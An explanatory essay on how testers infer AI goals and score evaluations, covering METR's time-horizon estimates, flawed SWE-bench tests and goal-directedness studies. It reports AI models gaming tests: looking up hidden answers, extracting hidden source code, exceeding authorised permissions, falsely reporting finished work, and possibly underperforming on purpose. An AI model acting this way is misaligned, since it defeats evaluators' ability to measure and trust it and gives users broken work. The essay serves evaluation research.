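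A system's statements about what it intends are still worth collecting, because a tester can check them against what the system does next. Suppose a laundry machine that earns its reward by washing dirty clothes says that it wants the clothes to be clean. A tester could give it a pile of clean clothes and some mud. A machine that only wanted the reward could muddy the clothes and then wash them, so leaving them alone would be some evidence that the statement is true.

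### Resources useful for almost any goal

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, proposed a measure that doesn't require the tester to know the system's goal. She objects to judging every agent by one fixed standard. For example, counting staples would underrate the intelligence of a machine that was covering the planet with paper clips. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same fault, since it scores every agent by the reward it receives.

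Taylor points out that the paper-clip machine and a staple machine would do many of the same things. Both would need energy, for example, and both might learn to get it from nuclear reactions. AI researchers call such aims convergent instrumental goals because they are useful for almost any final goal. Taylor roughly defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve these goals. Because the definition requires only a tendency, an agent that uses a good strategy but is unlucky can still count as intelligent.

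One reader replied that this might be a useful measure but could not be a definition, because an agent can show intelligence in a task that ends after one move. Answering a single mathematics question, for example, brings a person no energy or influence. Taylor answered that longer tasks matter more in practice, especially for the risks from AI. She added that scoring single answers for accuracy brings back the original problem, since a system that deliberately gave wrong answers would look unintelligent.

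Taylor notes that some goals make an agent score badly on her measure. A very impatient agent will not spend time gathering resources, and an agent that wants to die as soon as possible has no use for them. A brilliant hermit who wants only to think about prime numbers would score below a mediocre property developer. Wealth and power also raise an agent's score, so Stalin would again score highly. One could compare only agents that start with equal resources, but the hermit would still score below the developer. A tester who wants a single number must also decide how to weigh energy against influence.

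Another reader suggested measuring the range of goals that a system could achieve if it adopted them. This would be fairer to the hermit, who might be an excellent property developer if he wanted to be. The measure is easy to test on a system that accepts instructions, but Taylor doubted that it made sense for a machine whose only goal concerns paper clips. One would have to separate the part that holds the goal from the part that works out how to achieve it, and the machine may not have two such parts.

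### Goals that form during activity

All these methods assume that the goal exists before the activity begins. *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) argues that this leaves out the more basic part of intelligence, which is forming goals in the first place. On this view, general intelligence begins with finding or forming a problem, well before anyone solves it. A baby learning to talk does not start with something clear to say. When two strangers meet, neither knows what the other wants, and each may only discover what they want themselves as they talk.

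Weinbaum and Veitas argue that one cannot repair the usual definition by giving the agent a universal goal that includes all others, since whatever helps with some goals harms the rest. This is a good objection to an agent that pursues everything at once, but it doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter, who test an agent on one goal at a time. They also say that the definition excludes environments that contain other intelligent agents, but Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, and some of those contain other agents.

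Weinbaum and Veitas's point about goals is harder to answer. Suppose a child starts piling up blocks for no particular reason, notices that the pile looks like a castle, and adds a tower. If we score the whole afternoon against the goal of building a castle, we have to count the first half as luck, and we can't use the child's original goal instead because there wasn't one. Weinbaum and Veitas do not offer a numerical measure, and their idea of intelligence as a process of making sense of the world would be difficult to turn into one.

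A tester can still score the tower, because the child wanted it before building it. But a tester who allows goals to change could go back to choosing goals to fit the outcome, by saying that the child's goal changed every time a block fell. Orseau and colleagues faced this problem when their triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. With a single fixed goal, the path looked more like the work of a device. They therefore allowed the agent to switch goals, but each switch lowered the probability of the path under the agent hypothesis. One switch then explained the path much better than a table of reactions did, while an agent that needed a new goal at every step would have explained it less well than the table.

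## Whose intention counts when an AI is tested?

Most people who test an AI system assign it a goal, write a rule for scoring the result and publish the score. They do not try to work out the system's goal from its behaviour. This approach works as long as the rule rewards what the tester wanted and the system tries to achieve it. If one of these conditions fails, the tester can't tell which from the score alone.

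### One coding task, four results

Suppose a shop's invoicing program rounds sales tax incorrectly, and a tester asks an AI system to fix it. The tester wants a program that gets the tax right on any invoice, but the system passes if the program produces correct totals for just ten invoices, which the system isn't supposed to see. The system may be aiming for a working program, a pass, or something else.

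In one run, the system corrects the rounding and passes. In another, it finds the file with the ten invoices and writes a program that looks up their totals. That program also passes, but it will probably get the eleventh invoice wrong. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying a scoring rule in a way the tester did not want. In a third run, the system tries to correct the rounding but misunderstands refunds and gets two invoices wrong. In a fourth, it edits a comment in the code, reports that it has finished, and fails.

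| What the system does | What the tester wanted | Score | What the system pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the rounding | Achieved | Pass | A working program |
| Looks up the ten totals | Not achieved | Pass | A pass |
| Misunderstands refunds | Not achieved | Fail | A working program |
| Edits a comment | Not achieved | Fail | Something else, perhaps finishing quickly |

The repair and the lookup get the same score. Comparing each outcome with the system's own goal would not help the shop either. The lookup would get full marks because the system's goal was to pass and it did. So would the edited comment, if that system's goal was only to finish. The misunderstanding about refunds would be the only failure, although that system was the only one of the three that tried and failed to do what the tester asked.

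The last column of the table is partly guesswork, since the tester sees only what the system wrote and did. The tester can easily recognise the lookup from the code, whatever the system intended, but will find it harder to tell a poor attempt from no attempt.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that AI agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores, and that current tests seldom detect or penalise this. It describes one project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, that uses software to search the records of what each agent did.

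### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had to decide how to score reward hacking when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a person needs for the task. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that this is not how long the model itself can keep running.

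Witkin's *Against the METR graph* explains that METR records how often a model succeeds at each task and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. It would then succeed at 80 per cent of 2-hour tasks, 67 per cent of 4-hour tasks and 33 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Someone who needed it to succeed 80 per cent of the time could give it only tasks of up to 2 hours.

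METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallowed, instead of solving the task as expected. In one task, the model submitted intermediate work containing code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

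| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (runs discarded) | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest figure in the table, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

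A smaller example shows how the estimate depends on the rule for counting cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three properly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent (three out of six) if the tester discards the four cheating runs, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Judging by these tasks alone, its horizon is below 16 hours under the first rule, exactly 16 hours under the second and above 16 hours under the third.

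Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does what the tester wanted, given its tendency to cheat. This is close to what a customer would want to know. But it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the four tasks properly if it had found no way to cheat.

If cheating counts as success, the test measures how often the model can satisfy the scorer by any means. That is a real ability, but hours of human work are the wrong unit for it. If a person needs 100 hours to write a program and the model copies the answer from a hidden file, the 100 hours measure work the model did not do.

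Discarding the runs would give the right answer if the tasks the model cheated on were no harder for it than others of the same length. This is doubtful, since cheating helps a model most when it can't otherwise solve the task. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several especially informative long tasks, which is partly why the interval is so wide.

In the example, the model's success rate without cheating would have been between 30 and 70 per cent, depending on how many of the four tasks it could have solved properly. To narrow the range for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had to use other evidence. It concluded from the long-term trend and benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. The lowest estimate fits this conclusion, since Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure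 it* puts that estimate roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A tester could therefore get a different horizon for the same model by stating more clearly what is not allowed in the task.

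These estimates are imprecise even without a dispute about cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and a tester needs tasks that a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. In one new task, models designed tests for AI systems and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Expert scorers can judge by what they actually want instead of an approximation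 of it, but they are slower than software and may disagree with one another.

Another way to study cheating is to make honest success very unlikely. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they exceeded their permissions. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public version, exceeded its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI ran the test itself and published the results as part of Astra's launch, and they don't show how Astra behaves in situations unlike those tested.

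### Tests that reject correct work

A scoring rule can also fail a system that did exactly what the tester wanted. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, contains 500 problems from real open-source software projects. A model reads a bug description and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the defective ones.

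The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of about 82 problems (59.4 per cent).

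The most common flaw, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail. A further 18.8 per cent of the problems had tests for things that were not in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked fixes for two others.

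OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed, so the 59 per cent fault rate it found may not hold for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are about 16 per cent of the full 500. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, only slightly above the record.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that programmers had added this setting in a later version of the software. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem description, for some of the problems. A model that remembers an answer may not be trying to cheat, but its pass is poor evidence that it can repair unfamiliar software.

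OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the top score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1 per cent, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

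Some of these tests were so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks. Lenient tests may help explain how models scored 80.3 per cent when only 66 to 73 per cent of the tasks were sound. At least 8 points of that score must have come from tasks that OpenAI's researcher judged broken, or at least 14 points by the engineers' count.

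Cheating may account for some of those points. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

OpenAI has a motive to blame the tests when its models fail, so an independent check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the whole benchmark, reports that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks are unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI also counted solvable tasks with lenient tests.

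OpenAI attributes many of these faults to how the tests were created. The programmers who originally repaired the software wrote the tests to check their own repairs, not to define every acceptable solution. Such tests partly measure how closely a model's work resembles one programmer's repair.

### Ability and effort

When a system fails a fair test, the tester still has to find out whether it could not do the task or did not really try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, test the abilities that a task requires one at a time. From the results they predict how well a model would do if it used those abilities fully, and they compare this with how well it actually does. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

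GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

The models worked in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but a measurement was typically off by about 10 per cent. Averaging four measurements halves the error, so a model pursuing this goal should measure more than once.

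To test how accurately a model could measure, Everitt and colleagues had it estimate the height of one block as a separate task. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose the simulated towers average 17 centimetres, the model's real towers average 16, and towers made from two random blocks average 15. The model's goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring allows.

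A second task was to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third also required the model to build the towers, while the software sometimes replaced its action with a random one or interrupted the model with a passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all this with measuring.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full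 goal-directedness.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness depends on the model as well as the task. The combined tasks were longer, but their length did not explain why the models measured less. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved but still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

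Combining several steps may be an ability in itself, so failing to do it does not necessarily show a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues reply that the models nearly always understood how to approach the task, although in three of the four tasks some needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. Their method also assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tasks. If it uses less there too, the tester will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

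The method covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, and a model that measures each block only once may be serving that goal very well. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a model is only half goal-directed. The results are also weak evidence about current systems, since all eight models are now old. The researchers could not systematically test the reasoning models of the time, which kept inventing the simulated world's replies instead of waiting for them.

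A more recent study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), makes the same separation by first giving an agent standard capability tests. The researchers then altered the agent's surroundings. Changes that left the task equally difficult did not affect the agent much, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals did. The researchers also searched the model's internal activity for information about its goal, which gives a tester some evidence besides the behaviour being scored.

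### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

A test needs tasks that represent the right ability, as well as a fair scoring rule and a system that attempts the tasks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks by examining papers that leading conferences had published up to 2024.

About 78 per cent of the papers defined the property they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence of validity, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Without such tests or estimates, readers cannot tell whether a difference in scores is due to chance. On a benchmark of 500 questions, chance typically moves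 a score of 80 per cent by nearly two points.

Some flaws in the benchmarks are easy to miss. Mathematics competitions that ban calculators use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score on their questions doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks require a particular answer format, so a model that reasons correctly may still fail because it gets the format wrong.

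Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the property, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused material, check whether models have seen the answers, use statistics, study the errors, and explain why the test is valid. Studying the errors would have exposed the tests that required `get_annotation`, but not the program that looked up ten invoice totals, so testers need to study the passes as well.

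The percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The review also did not cover benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two statistical checks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with benchmarks for other abilities (discriminant validity). The second check is harder to pass because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. Agreement between two mathematics benchmarks is therefore only weak evidence that either one measures mathematics in particular.

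### Matching the score to the question

How a tester should score the four invoicing runs depends on what someone wants to learn from them.

| Question | Whose goal sets the standard | Reward hacking | No real attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the system useful to me? | The user's | Failure | Failure |
| What is it able to do? | The tester's | Close the shortcut and repeat | Encourage it and repeat |
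| How dangerous could it be? | An attacker's, or the system's own | Evidence of ability | Inconclusive |

METR's standard method is roughly right for a user, because a program that only looks up ten totals is worthless to the shop. It may be worse than a program that obviously fails, since the owner could use it for weeks before noticing.

The best evidence of usefulness comes from the user's own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed on their own 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

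Even METR's lowest estimate implies that GPT-5.6 Sol would complete half of all 11-hour tasks, so OpenAI's agents did considerably worse on real research than METR's figure suggests. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the methods of estimating human time differ. But Lee gives good reasons to expect such a gap. Real tasks depend on other tasks and other people, their goals can change during the work, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

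A tester who wants to measure capability should treat cheating and idleness as missing information. The tester can hide the invoices properly, ask again, or use a harness that suits the model better. If a correct solution fails because of an arbitrary function name, the tester should correct the score.

A test of danger measures what a system could do if it pursued a goal that neither its user nor its developer wants. Reward hacking is informative because finding a hidden file takes some of the same skills as breaking into a company's computers. Safeguards that make a product refuse harmful requests interfere with this measurement, so testers prefer to remove them.

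The UK's AI Security Institute had OpenAI's models attack a simulated company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute said the results showed only the minimum the models could do. A system that deliberately underperforms will also score below its ability, so its score is only a lower bound. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures therefore do not prove that it can't break into such a network.
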